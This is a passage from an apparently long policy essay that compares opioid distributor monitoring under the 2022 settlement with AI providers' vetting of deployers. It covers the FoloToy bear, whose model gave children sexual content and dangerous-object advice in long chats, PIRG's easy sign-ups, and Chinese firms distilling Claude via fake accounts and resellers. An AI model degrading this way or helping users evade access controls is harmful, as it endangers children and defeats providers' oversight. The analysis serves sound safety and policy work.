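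The monitor must judge each company by that company's own procedures and may not use one company's information to assess another. This makes it hard for the monitor to point out that one distributor allows what the other two would block. None of the required reviews includes a count of valid prescriptions that went unfilled because of a blocked order, so the monitor could find a company fully compliant while patients went without medicine.

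The monitor sends each report to the distributor concerned and the states' committee, and neither appears to have released any. Mallinckrodt, by contrast, posts its own monitor's reports on its website. There is no public sign that the parties have amended the monitoring rules since 2022. The monitor's five-year term probably ends in 2027, but the rules continue until 2032. Unless the states and the companies agree on another arrangement, the monitor's part in enforcement will end when its term does.

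A state that suspects a breach must normally give notice, meet the company and let it correct the problem before suing. Companies that follow the rules in good faith are also presumed to be acting reasonably under the participating states' existing rules on diversion. This protection matters to the companies, which have spent nine years arguing with Huntington about what was reasonable. Model providers might accept detailed duties more readily if they received similar protection.

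### The clearinghouse

Each distributor's limit applies only to its own sales. Suppose pharmacies of a certain size normally need about 10,000 oxycodone tablets a month, and each of the three distributors limits one such pharmacy to 12,000. That pharmacy could order 11,000 from each and receive 33,000, more than three times the normal amount, without exceeding any limit.

The settlement addresses this problem with a shared database called the clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022), which invited bids to build it, describes how it should work. The distributors submit their sales of every prescription medicine, daily or almost daily, along with the names of pharmacies they have dropped or refused over concerns about controlled drugs. Each distributor can then see a pharmacy's total orders from all the distributors,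 but not how much each competitor sold. In the example, all three would see 33,000 tablets and could compare that total with the 12,000 each had considered reasonable.

The clearinghouse would be more up to date than the purchase-history tool that the DEA introduced in 2018, and would also cover medicines that are not controlled substances. The plan also included prescription data, such as the prescriber, the patient's postal code and the method of payment. State authorities could search all of this data.

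Hiding competitors' figures only partly protects commercial secrets. A pharmacy must list its other distributors on the questionnaire. If a pharmacy has only two distributors, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn what the other sold. So the agreement also bars the companies from using the totals for anything except preventing diversion.

Once the distributors know the total, they have to decide which of them should stop supplying the pharmacy. If all three refuse, the pharmacy receives nothing, even though its patients may need 10,000 tablets. All three keep shipping if each waits for the others to stop. In a later phase, the clearinghouse was to set limits for the whole market, divide orders among a pharmacy's suppliers and tell distributors what to ship. Any of the three distributors could opt out of this phase.

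Phase 1 was due to begin in November 2023, and limits were tentatively due to be set centrally in November 2025. It is unclear whether either happened. An undated McKesson page about its monitoring program describes the clearinghouse in the future tense. Even a working clearinghouse would miss purchases from other wholesalers, such as those made by A-Plus Care Pharmacy in Cabell County, until those wholesalers joined.

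A deployer can similarly divide its requests among several model providers, so that none sees the whole pattern. Pooling information about deployers would be harder than pooling drug orders, because tablets of the same drug can be added up across suppliers, whereas a harmful project may consist of many different requests that each look innocent.

### Pharmacies and patients under the new limits

The new limits began more than a year before the clearinghouse was due to start. In *Secret limits to stop 'suspicious' Xanax and Adderall orders*, Swetlitz (2023) interviewed independent pharmacists who could not get enough medicine to fill valid prescriptions. Richard Glotzer, a pharmacist in Millwood, New York, said that Cardinal sent him 100 pills for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in February 2023, compared with about 3,700 the month before, because he had reached his limit.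 These drugs were already scarce, but Glotzer said he could not order them even when Cardinal had them in stock.

Benjamin Jolley, in Salt Lake City, said Cardinal stopped sending him any controlled drugs after he reached his limit for a single product, fentanyl lozenges. He turned away hundreds of patients, including people with cancer pain. He thought Cardinal had decided to make these patients "someone else's problem" by sending them to pharmacies with a different supplier. Cardinal acknowledged that the limits had caused some supply problems and said it worked with each pharmacy to resolve them.

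The settlement does not require distributors to cut off all controlled drugs whenever a pharmacy exceeds one limit, although a comment submitted to the California State Board of Pharmacy (2024) claims that it does. AmerisourceBergen cancels only the flagged items, so Cardinal's broader cut-off of Jolley's pharmacy appears to have been its own choice.

Becker's Hospital Review's *$21B opioid settlement is 'disrupting patient care,' APhA CEO says* cites a March 2023 New York Times report that distributors had cancelled tens of thousands of orders. This does not show how many patients went without medicine, because a pharmacy might reorder the same drug several times or find it elsewhere. Glotzer, for example, got some of his from McKesson. A clearinghouse that stopped rogue pharmacies from splitting their orders could also stop honest ones from turning to another distributor.

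Krista Tongring, a former DEA attorney, told Swetlitz that keeping the threshold secret prevents pharmacies from arranging their orders to stay just below it. Some pharmacists still work around the limit. Matt Weisser, a pharmacist near Seattle, sometimes bought double-strength painkillers for patients to cut in half, and he arranged with a doctor for one prescription to fall due after the monthly limit reset.

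The harm is clearest with buprenorphine, an opioid that treats opioid addiction by reducing craving and withdrawal. For *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia, mostly in focus groups. They report that medicines for opioid addiction cut the risk of death by more than half, and that buprenorphine is involved in only about 2 percent of opioid overdose deaths. Yet pharmacists described rationing it. One in Texas tried to limit out-of-town prescriptions to keep enough for regular customers, including those with cancer. Another, in West Virginia, said a pharmacy next to an addiction clinic had reached its limit with two weeks left in the period.

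A limit based on similar pharmacies in the area would predictably be too low for that pharmacy. The agreement allows, but does not require, a distributor to consider a pharmacy's business model. It also lists buprenorphine without naloxone, an ingredient that discourages misuse, as a high-risk formulation.

Interviews can show how limits interrupt treatment but not how often. Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*, surveyed 601 patients in five states in August and September 2024. About 32 percent had gone without buprenorphine in the past year because they could not fill a prescription, and a quarter of those had missed a week or more. Of the 165 who reported a problem at the pharmacy, only 15 (2.5 percent of all patients surveyed) had heard that it could not order the drug because of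 an order limit or a backorder.

The true share could be higher. The most common problem, reported by 90 patients, was that the pharmacy had to order buprenorphine, and some pharmacies may keep little in stock for fear of reaching a limit. Other patients had insurance problems or met pharmacists who hesitated to accept a prescription from a telemedicine provider. The survey shows that interruptions are common, but it does not support blaming most of them on distributors.

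### What happened when the authorities removed suppliers

Economists have studied whether removing suppliers reduces harm or sends users to other suppliers. Soliman's *Disrupting drug markets* (2025) looked at federal crackdowns on doctors who overprescribed opioids, using American data from 2006 to 2014. About 1 percent of the doctors who prescribed opioids accounted for almost half of all doses, according to the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025).

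Soliman told the American Economic Association that action against a single doctor reduced the supply of prescription opioids in the county by about 10 percent. The decline grew over time, and the supply did not simply move to neighboring areas. Many users switched to heroin, but total overdose deaths fell. Soliman explains this as a trade-off in which fewer people start using opioids while some existing users turn to more dangerous drugs.

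The trade-off can change over time. Suppose a crackdown in one county pushes 50 existing users to heroin, which raises each user's yearly risk of death by 2 percentage points and causes one extra death a year. The crackdown also prevents 100 people a year from becoming addicted, each of whom would have had a 0.5 percent yearly risk of death.

| Year | Extra deaths from heroin | Deaths prevented among people who never started |
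|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The crackdown increases deaths in the first year, and it takes three years for the lives it saves to offset them. Treating existing users, for example with buprenorphine, would shorten that period, while a limit that keeps them from getting buprenorphine would lengthen it.

Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* studied a broader set of closures, covering pharmacies and distributors as well as prescribers. It compared counties by when and how much enforcement they experienced between 2006 and 2014, and found large reductions in both opioid supply and death rates. The comparison is informative if the counties would otherwise have followed similar trends. It would exaggerate the benefit if authorities tended to act where the problem was about to decline anyway.

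A change that affected every user of one drug had a worse result. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, made its tablets harder to abuse. In a 2018 study cited by the Niskanen Center think tank, Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found that heroin deaths rose sharply afterward in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin.

These studies support removing the worst suppliers, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of the 2022 settlement, which limits every retail pharmacy that the three distributors supply. Their data also end in 2014, before illicit fentanyl became the main cause of opioid deaths. Someone who loses access to prescription tablets now may turn to fentanyl, which is more dangerous than heroin, and fewer people may now start using opioids through prescription tablets. Both changes make the earlier benefits harder to repeat.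 A deployer or end user who loses access to a monitored AI model may similarly switch to a downloadable one that nobody monitors.

### Strict limits or more investigation

The best argument for strict limits is how staff at McKesson, AmerisourceBergen and Masters used their discretion before 2022. An outsider can check a firm limit more easily than thousands of judgments about individual pharmacies. A firm limit also protects compliance staff, who can tell a valuable customer that they have no power to make an exception.

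But most pharmacies are honest, so even an accurate limit will mainly stop orders from honest ones. Suppose a distributor supplies 10,000 pharmacies, of which 100 divert drugs. In a given month, its limits stop orders from 90 of the 100 and from 5 percent of the 9,900 honest pharmacies, or 495. About 85 percent of the pharmacies whose orders are stopped are therefore honest. If staff investigate before cancelling, they can release most of the honest pharmacies' orders. If the system cancels automatically, patients suffer for every error.

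The distributor has little financial reason to correct such errors. Blocking an honest pharmacy costs it the small profit on a few sales and perhaps the account, while supplying a rogue one could bring another lawsuit. After years of weak penalties, a $21 billion settlement could easily make distributors too cautious. A spokesperson for AmerisourceBergen told Swetlitz that distributors needed more guidance on how to balance the two risks.

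Secrecy about the limits is harder to defend than the limits. A rogue pharmacy can discover its limit by ordering more until the distributor cancels an order, and it may be more willing to experiment than an honest one. Distributors could keep their formulas secret and still warn a pharmacy that its next order might be canceled, which would give it time to request an increase or send patients elsewhere. The agreement forbids such warnings, presumably because of abuses like the one at AmerisourceBergen. Allowing only compliance staff to send warnings, with a copy to the state, would have reduced the risk of abuse.

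The agreement also sets no deadline for answering a pharmacy's request for a higher limit, and Swetlitz reports that these decisions take time while patients look for their medicine elsewhere. A distributor must tell the state within five business days of dropping a pharmacy, but has no deadline for deciding whether an honest pharmacy may resume buying. The agreement gives the pharmacy no right of appeal.

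## FoloToy: a toymaker suspended after an outside test

Most model providers ask new deployers far less than the 2022 opioid settlement requires distributors to ask new pharmacies. OpenAI suspended the Singapore toymaker FoloToy in November 2025, only after a consumer group bought its teddy bear and talked to it. The bear was back on sale within about two weeks, and the evidence conflicts on whether FoloToy ever regained access to OpenAI's models.

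### What the testers found

The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, included AI toys for the first time in 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published on November 13, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and fully tested three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, cost $99 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a website.

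Kumma, running on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it tended to offer a little information and change the subject. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, its safeguards broke down, and once a tester raised a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in detail and brought up new ones. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

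In one of the best-known examples, Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The testers had switched it to Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, so this example did not involve OpenAI.

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, refused most of the same questions, even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data but doesn't name the model inside the toy. If Grok used an OpenAI model, most of the difference probably came from what each toymaker had built around the model.

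Before publication, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on children's products that use its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require deployers to "keep minors safe", and said it offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG could not determine whether deployers had to use the tools.

### The suspension

Landymore writes in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI confirmed the suspension on a Friday, apparently November 14, the day after the report came out. FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit of every product.

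OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company's policies forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18, and that "we monitor and enforce them" (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). In that statement, she gave the rule FoloToy broke but didn't say whether OpenAI had read FoloToy's logged traffic, whether its classifiers had ever flagged the bear, or whether any real child had had such a conversation. OpenAI could probably have checked using its logs.

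If OpenAI's classifiers flagged the bear and nobody followed up, OpenAI had the same problem as Masters, whose staff ignored the orders its program held. If the classifiers flagged nothing, the filter was at fault, as it was at Southwood. PIRG needed only a $99 toy and some long conversations to find the problem.

### Back on sale

FoloToy announced on a Monday in late November, probably the 24th, that it was selling its toys again. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore quotes the company describing the audit as a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added new safety rules to its cloud system. The website where owners choose a model for Kumma now listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore took this to mean that OpenAI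 had lifted the suspension, but neither company replied when asked.

PIRG then retested Kumma, and the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because FoloToy had read PIRG's report and knew which topics to block. Ars Technica also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension. Outsiders therefore can't tell what FoloToy would have had to prove to regain access.

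In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy might have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. The last explanation would also make the advertising false, since GPT-5.1 is not one of those models. FoloToy could also have bought access through an intermediary, in which case OpenAI's statement and FoloToy's advertising could both have been accurate.

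### PIRG signs up as a toymaker

PIRG also tested how easily a toymaker could get access to AI models. In research published in March 2026, it applied for developer accounts at five providers under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Most of them required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

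PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's.

| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Asked about intended use at sign-up | PIRG built a simulated toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
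| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | No | No |
| xAI | 13 | No | No |

The providers' rules for deployers differ more than their sign-up forms do. Google forbids using its models in any service directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors if the deployer protects those users. Anthropic has additional terms for such products, but NBC News found that they never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organizations. xAI's consumer terms exclude children under 13, but its business terms do not.

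OpenAI replied that it has strict policies, takes action against developers who break them, and runs classifiers to help protect minors. Anthropic told NBC News that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC News.

PIRG also found more than 20 toys on sale whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose makers claimed to use Google's. These counts are uncertain, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models.

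The results show that the providers did little vetting, but more vetting might not have stopped PIRG from getting access. A harmless prototype of a talking bear broke no evident rule at OpenAI or Anthropic. Only Google's terms clearly prohibited it, and Google didn't ask PIRG about it.

OpenAI still does not require prior approval for a product like this, and it is unclear whether the other four providers have changed their rules for children's products since March. The toys have not improved much. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma, the filters became less reliable as conversations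 went on.

### Serving children whom the provider excludes

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet toys for children as young as three appear to run on them. R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's work on online life, argues that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let "anyone with a credit card" build a children's product on the same technology.

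The two policies are easier to reconcile than Cross suggests. A general chatbot has to serve adults too, and the company that runs it may know a user's age only from what the user says. A toymaker knows that its users are children, so it can limit the topics, give parents controls and keep conversations short. Miko 3, the third toy PIRG tested in 2025, normally treated each question as the start of a new conversation, and in its chat mode it remembered only a few exchanges. This made the toy duller but gave conversations less opportunity to drift toward sex or drugs.

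This argument only works if the deployer takes such steps. Kumma had no age setting, and FoloToy's website made no claim of robust safeguards. Even a careful toymaker can't retrain GPT-4o to behave better once a conversation has lasted half an hour. It can end the conversation earlier or add a second filter, but only if it knows about the weakness. The provider probably knows more about it. A provider that allows children's products should therefore set specific conditions, such as a limit on conversation length, and check that the finished toy meets them. If the provider only gives a general instruction to keep minors safe, the toymaker has to discover the model's faults itself.

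Google doesn't seem to have applied its outright ban consistently. Murray and colleagues mention a case study published by Google that seems to imply its Gemini model helps provide safeguards for the products of Miko, which sells robots for children aged 5 to 10. An unenforced ban may be worse than permission with conditions, because it gives a toymaker a reason to hide what it is building, and the provider then can't set any conditions.

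### Would asking have helped?

FoloToy sold its toys openly, so it would probably have told OpenAI that it made them. OpenAI would then have had a list of every customer that plans to make something for children, which Cross says she would want in OpenAI's position. It could have applied stricter filters to those customers' traffic, or bought their products and tried them. Buying one of each of the 20 or so toys said to use its models, at $100 to $200 each, would have cost $2,000 to $4,000, plus staff time.

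But asking achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the answer, as Southwood's questionnaire showed. Anthropic asked PIRG the right question, and PIRG still built a working simulated bear in under 15 minutes. It is unclear what PIRG answered, or whether the answer would have led Anthropic to check the product later.

Sign-up is also a poor time for a thorough check because the product usually doesn't exist yet. A provider could let anyone build a prototype and require a review of the finished product before traffic passes a certain level. A company with thousands of toys in use would reach that level quickly, but a hobbyist who makes a talking bear for one child never would. The provider could also search deployers' instructions to the model for undeclared toys, since an instruction to speak as a friendly teddy bear is easy to spot.

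The review would delay honest companies, and a toymaker could still change its product afterward. The review would also do little about customers who lie about who they are. Still, it seems well suited to catching honest but careless companies like FoloToy.

Even basic identification of toymakers and their AI providers would be an improvement. In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI teddy sold for children aged three, and it answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that nobody could find out who made the teddy. If the maker bought access directly from a provider, that provider has its billing details, but parents and journalists can't tell which provider to ask.

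### A replacement one setting away

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy removed some of Kumma's model options but did not disable the toy. Owners could change the model from a menu, which already included Mistral Large before the suspension. A pharmacy that loses its distributor, by contrast, has to persuade another one to supply it. It is unclear whether Mistral took any action over the match-lighting instructions.

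Changing models can make a toy safer or more dangerous. Suppose children have 10,000 conversations a month with a toy, and 1 percent of them, or 100, go badly wrong. The provider cuts off the toymaker, which switches to a model that fails 3 percent of the time. Even if bad publicity halves the toy's use, the remaining 5,000 conversations produce 150 failures. With this model, failures drop only if use falls by more than two thirds. If the replacement instead fails 0.5 percent of the time, they drop even if use stays the same.

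Landymore suspected that most of FoloToy's safety overhaul was replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, a newer OpenAI model made Kumma safer, and a fully effective suspension would have prevented FoloToy from using it. OpenAI could instead have suspended FoloToy until it moved to a safer model and passed a test with long conversations. This would have protected children in the meantime and given FoloToy a reason to stay with a provider that monitors it.

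The suspension still had some effect. FoloToy withdrew its whole range and made changes, but PIRG's report and the press coverage were also pressing it to act, so it is hard to say how much the loss of access added. A cut-off would have more effect if other providers asked new customers about it, as distributors must under the opioid settlement. In PIRG's test, four of the five providers asked no substantive questions, so a toymaker that had just lost access elsewhere would not have had to lie to sign up with them.

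The case is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a larger customer, because FoloToy was presumably worth very little to it. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would also suspend Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which it had announced a partnership in 2025. This has not been tested. The National (2025) reported that by December 2025 Mattel had delayed its first product with OpenAI.

### Models that anyone can download

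A toymaker can avoid a cut-off by downloading a model's weights and running the model on its own servers. The developer may attach a license that forbids certain uses, and many of the policies Klyman compared cover models of this kind. But the toy's requests never reach the developer, so the developer has no logs to read, can't screen the requests with a classifier, and can't block a toymaker or an end user. A toymaker with some technical skill can also retrain the model to refuse less.

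If an outside tester then found that such a toy gave children dangerous advice, the developer could declare the license void and sue. That might stop an established company in a country whose courts would enforce the license, but it wouldn't stop a maker that nobody can identify. The developer could also withdraw the model from download sites, but every existing copy would keep working. In this respect the model is like a pill that has left the DEA's closed system, except that the toymaker can copy the model without limit.

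A duty to monitor deployers therefore makes little sense for the developer of a downloadable model, however strict its license. The developer can still test the model before release, including in long conversations with a simulated child, train it to handle them better, and decide whether to release it at all. Some monitoring remains possible when a deployer uses the model through a hosting company instead of running it itself, because the host handles the requests and can refuse them. The host then has the distributor's role, though it may know much less than the developer about the model's weaknesses.

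Retailers and legislators can act on a toy without knowing which model is inside. In early December 2026, Amazon removed dozens of AI toys that PIRG and NBC had identified in their tests, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). California's four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 begins on January 1, 2027, and New York's five-year ban on certain toys for children 12 and under begins on February 22.

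These measures cover toys built on downloaded models, which no provider can cut off, but they can also remove safer toys along with the worst. The child advocacy group Fairplay counted Miko's and Curio's toys among those that Amazon removed, although both had refused most of PIRG's dangerous questions in 2025 and PIRG had noted further improvements in Miko 3 since then. Some of Fairplay's objections apply even to a well-behaved toy, because the group thinks young children need human company instead. For a regulator concerned only with dangerous answers, however, losing the safer toys is a drawback, as it is when a distributor's limits stop an honest pharmacy's orders. Amazon has not explained how it will decide which brands to approve.

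## Fake accounts and resellers: diversion of model access

FoloToy was open about its business, but other customers hide who they are. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models to businesses in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, yet it has accused several Chinese AI companies of using Claude through tens of thousands of fake accounts to train competing models.

### The fake accounts at Anthropic

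The companies allegedly used distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model, which Anthropic's terms forbid, lets a company copy abilities that it would have taken much longer to develop on its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns that the company attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

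A single request could look harmless. One customer asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest businesses might. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a small customer-service bot might need, so a per-account limit would have caught little.

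Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and technical data attached to the requests. Other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same customers. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and acted at coordinated times, and the data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

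### Accusations and replies

In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that the Qwen lab of Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The figures had grown again by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies:

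| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
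| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The figures cover different periods, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the companies. The Alibaba figure covers later weeks than the June letter did, and Anthropic may have linked more accounts to the company since then.

In a joint advisory on distillation that month, three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made similar accusations against five of the seven companies, plus StepFun. They added that the Chinese government probably knew. This supports Anthropic's account, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and its competitors.

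DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

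Responding to the agencies' accusations, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, argued that American companies also distill models, including Chinese ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

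These replies defend distillation in general. Apart from a blanket denial, they do not address the narrower accusation that companies used false identities to get a service the seller had refused them. The charge of double standards is more awkward for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But even if Anthropic improperly trained its models on other people's work, it can still decide whom to serve.

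By mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of threat information. The providers' own measures may have had more effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, partly to tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. New American limits on overseas data centers took effect in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed.

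Anthropic had reason to investigate without a regulator threatening a penalty, because a distilled copy of Claude competes with Claude and Anthropic bears much of the loss. A provider loses far less when a toy running its model tells a child where to find knives, unless people find out. The distillation cases are therefore good evidence of what a provider can detect when it wants to, but weak evidence of how hard it will look for harm to other people.

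### Resale as diversion

The companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which obtain access and resell it without permission. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

This resembles diversion in the drug trade, where a rogue pharmacy bought tablets under a valid registration and passed them on for illicit use. A proxy service similarly opens accounts as an ordinary customer and passes the access to companies that Anthropic excludes. In both cases, the customer looks acceptable to the supplier, and the forbidden use happens further down the chain. Mallinckrodt could use its direct customers' rebate claims to trace sales beyond them, but a model provider receives no such records from a reseller it never approved.

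Resale is not always diversion, since Amazon resells access with the developers' agreement and every deployer passes some access on to its end users. A general writing assistant and a proxy service can both send thousands of unrelated requests from many people, so the provider may need to know what the customer is selling to tell them apart.

Diverted access also differs from diverted tablets because a buyer can save the model's replies and use them repeatedly. Cutting off the account stops further collection but doesn't recover the replies already saved. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have prevented.

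End users can be victims too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer working for a Chinese state-owned company unknowingly sent internal code and working login credentials to Anthropic this way.

Some resellers use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's requests, so a provider that correctly detects abuse may blame the wrong party. In a separate case in the September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In such cases, the provider should block the key at once, call the company that owns it, and issue a new one. It should not close the company's account, because the company is a victim of the theft.

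### How providers watch their customers

Classifiers usually provide the first warning, and Anthropic has built some to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities. When Anthropic is confident that a group of requests is part of a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts that sent them.

Providers also look for unusual patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use and for an unusual amount of use per subscription. The first check would have caught the internet pharmacies that Southwood's filter missed.

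Human investigators then try to find out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic prefers to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before it acts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. But if accounts stay open during an investigation, their users can keep collecting the model's replies.

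Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are when it detects signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify their organization with a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. If every account needed this check, opening 24,000 accounts within a year would take about 6,000 documents. A determined company might still obtain them, but the accounts would cost it much more.

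Providers offer different levels of access for sensitive uses. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models more freely for defensive work. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. By September it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, possibly because the companies could not get access to them.

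Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters used these routes most often to gain access. A provider that relaxes its filters for security researchers therefore needs to check those researchers more carefully than other customers.

Providers also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Anthropic issued such reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. These reports help other companies recognize the same methods. However, Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot use the reports to estimate how common misuse is or how many honest customers lost access by mistake.

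### Most flags fall on honest deployers

Like the distributors' limits, even an accurate classifier mostly catches honest customers when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 deployers, of which 100 misuse its model. A detector catches 95 percent of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- 95 of the 100 deployers that misuse the model
- 999 of the 99,900 honest deployers

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9 percent, are correct. If the provider cut off every flagged deployer, it would cut off about ten honest businesses for each guilty one. That would be justified only if the misuse prevented at each guilty deployer would have done more than about ten times the harm of a mistaken cut-off. An attempt to get help with a biological weapon could be that harmful, but most breaches of an acceptable use policy would not be.

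Running the detector every month makes the problem worse. If its mistakes were independent from month to month, an honest deployer would have about an 11 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year.

A second check improves the odds considerably, provided it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose an investigator asks each flagged deployer what it is building and compares the answer with its website and product. The check confirms 90 percent of the guilty deployers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the honest ones. Now suppose instead that the investigator only rereads the same requests, and that half of the false flags look just as suspicious the second time:

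| Method | Guilty deployers flagged | Honest deployers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Independent second check | About 86 | About 50 | 63% |
| Second check that repeats half the errors | About 86 | About 525 | 14% |

The repeated errors could come from security companies, whose legitimate work resembles hacking. Reading more of their requests would not help much to tell the two apart, but checking a client contract or calling the client might.

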